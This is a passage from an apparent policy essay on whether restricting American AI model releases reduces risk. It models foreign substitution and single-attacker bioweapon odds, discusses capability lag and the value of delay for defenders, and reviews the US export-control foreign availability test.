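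Gomes's objection needs another number, because the formula counts all use as equally risky. Suppose each unit of foreign use carries *k* times the risk of the domestic use it replaces. Total risk in this example goes from 100 to 10 + 72*k*, so the rule reduces use by 18 per cent but increases risk if *k* is more than 1.25. Nobody knows whether it is, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk from open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

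### When one user is enough

The net cut is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as automated spam, but it is misleading for a model that could help one person start an epidemic.

Suppose 50 people would misuse such a model if they could get it, and each would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. If the number of people with access fell by a net 18 per cent, to 41, the chance would be 98.7 per cent. Even a 90 per cent cut would leave five people and a 41 per cent chance. The real result could be worse, because the people most determined to cause harm are also the most likely to look for a foreign model.

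For this kind of danger, the value of a domestic restriction depends on how long it takes before anyone can get a foreign model with the same dangerous ability. Until then, the restriction can protect everyone, provided that the restricted model's weights don't leak. After that, it does little to stop a determined attacker.

The capability lag gives a rough idea of how long that might be. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, and the US government's evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to National Law Review. But a lag based on overall scores could overstate or understate the lag for a particular ability. The time also depends on the first foreign developer to reach that ability, so having several developers tends to shorten it.

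A delay is valuable if defenders use it. Suppose they need four months to fix the weaknesses a new model can find, and a published copy would carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each of those months. Keeping the model closed until they finish avoids a risk of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic followed this logic when it gave Mythos only to trusted partners for defensive work. If nobody uses the time, the same danger arrives four months later. Four months is also more useful against some threats than others, because software companies can fix many weaknesses in that time but few countries could develop and stockpile a vaccine.

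How much time a licence gains depends on which models it covers. If it holds back the best closed models, it could gain as much time as foreign developers lag behind, and perhaps more, since they would have nothing new to distill. The futility argument is strongest against a licence that covers only American open-weight releases, which may gain no time at all because Chinese developers already publish most of the best open models and an equivalent may already be online.

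### Foreign availability

American export law already has a test for whether foreign supply has made a control useless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* applies to items that the United States controls for national security reasons. Foreign availability exists if an item meets four conditions:

- The country in question can actually get it, either from its own producers or from a third country.
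- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- It is of comparable quality.

A Chinese open-weight model easily passes the first two tests if the country is China. Quantity is harder to assess. For a country on the regulation's list of controlled countries, which includes China and Russia, the foreign supply must be enough to meet its military needs. Since copies are free, an assessor would have to ask whether the country has enough chips to run the model.

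Quality would probably cause the most argument. Under the regulation, it includes an item's function, performance and technological approach, as well as any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control. Whether a foreign model was comparable would therefore depend on the purpose of the June directive. Kimi K2.7 might have counted as comparable if the concern was the flaw that Amazon's researchers found, but even K3 would probably have fallen short if the concern was advanced hacking ability.

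A company can ask for an assessment at any time if it has credible evidence. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. A positive finding normally ends the licence requirement, or gets a refused licence approved. The president can override it for six months, but must use that time to negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply. Under the eCFR's *§ 768.7 Procedures*, he can extend the override by up to a year if the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, the control must end. A national restriction can therefore continue alongside foreign supply for up to 18 months, and after that only if the other country agrees to end it.

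The test doesn't apply to controls imposed for foreign policy reasons or to rules on releasing a model at home. It also excludes the encryption products that moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department in 1996, so exporters could not use it to demand decontrol based on their surveys of foreign encryption. Congress mostly repealed the export law behind the test in 2018. Under the replacement, officials who identify emerging technologies for control must consider how far other countries have developed them, but they can still impose controls if a foreign equivalent exists.

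Companies rarely use the procedure. In an undated notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau estimated that there would be two respondents and that each would spend 255 hours on the paperwork.

AI safety researchers use a similar idea called marginal risk, which is how much a release changes a danger compared with what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus in favour of judging open-weight models this way. This is sensible for a single release, but successive developers could each truthfully claim to add very little while together making a dangerous ability available to everyone. A regulator would therefore need to compare each new model with a fixed limit as well as with the last one published.

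The legal test is also slow for products that become outdated this quickly. If Anthropic had asked for an assessment of Fable 5 on the day of the June directive, and the Bureau had begun it at once, the Secretary would have had until 12 October to decide. By then the controls had been gone for over three months, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2.
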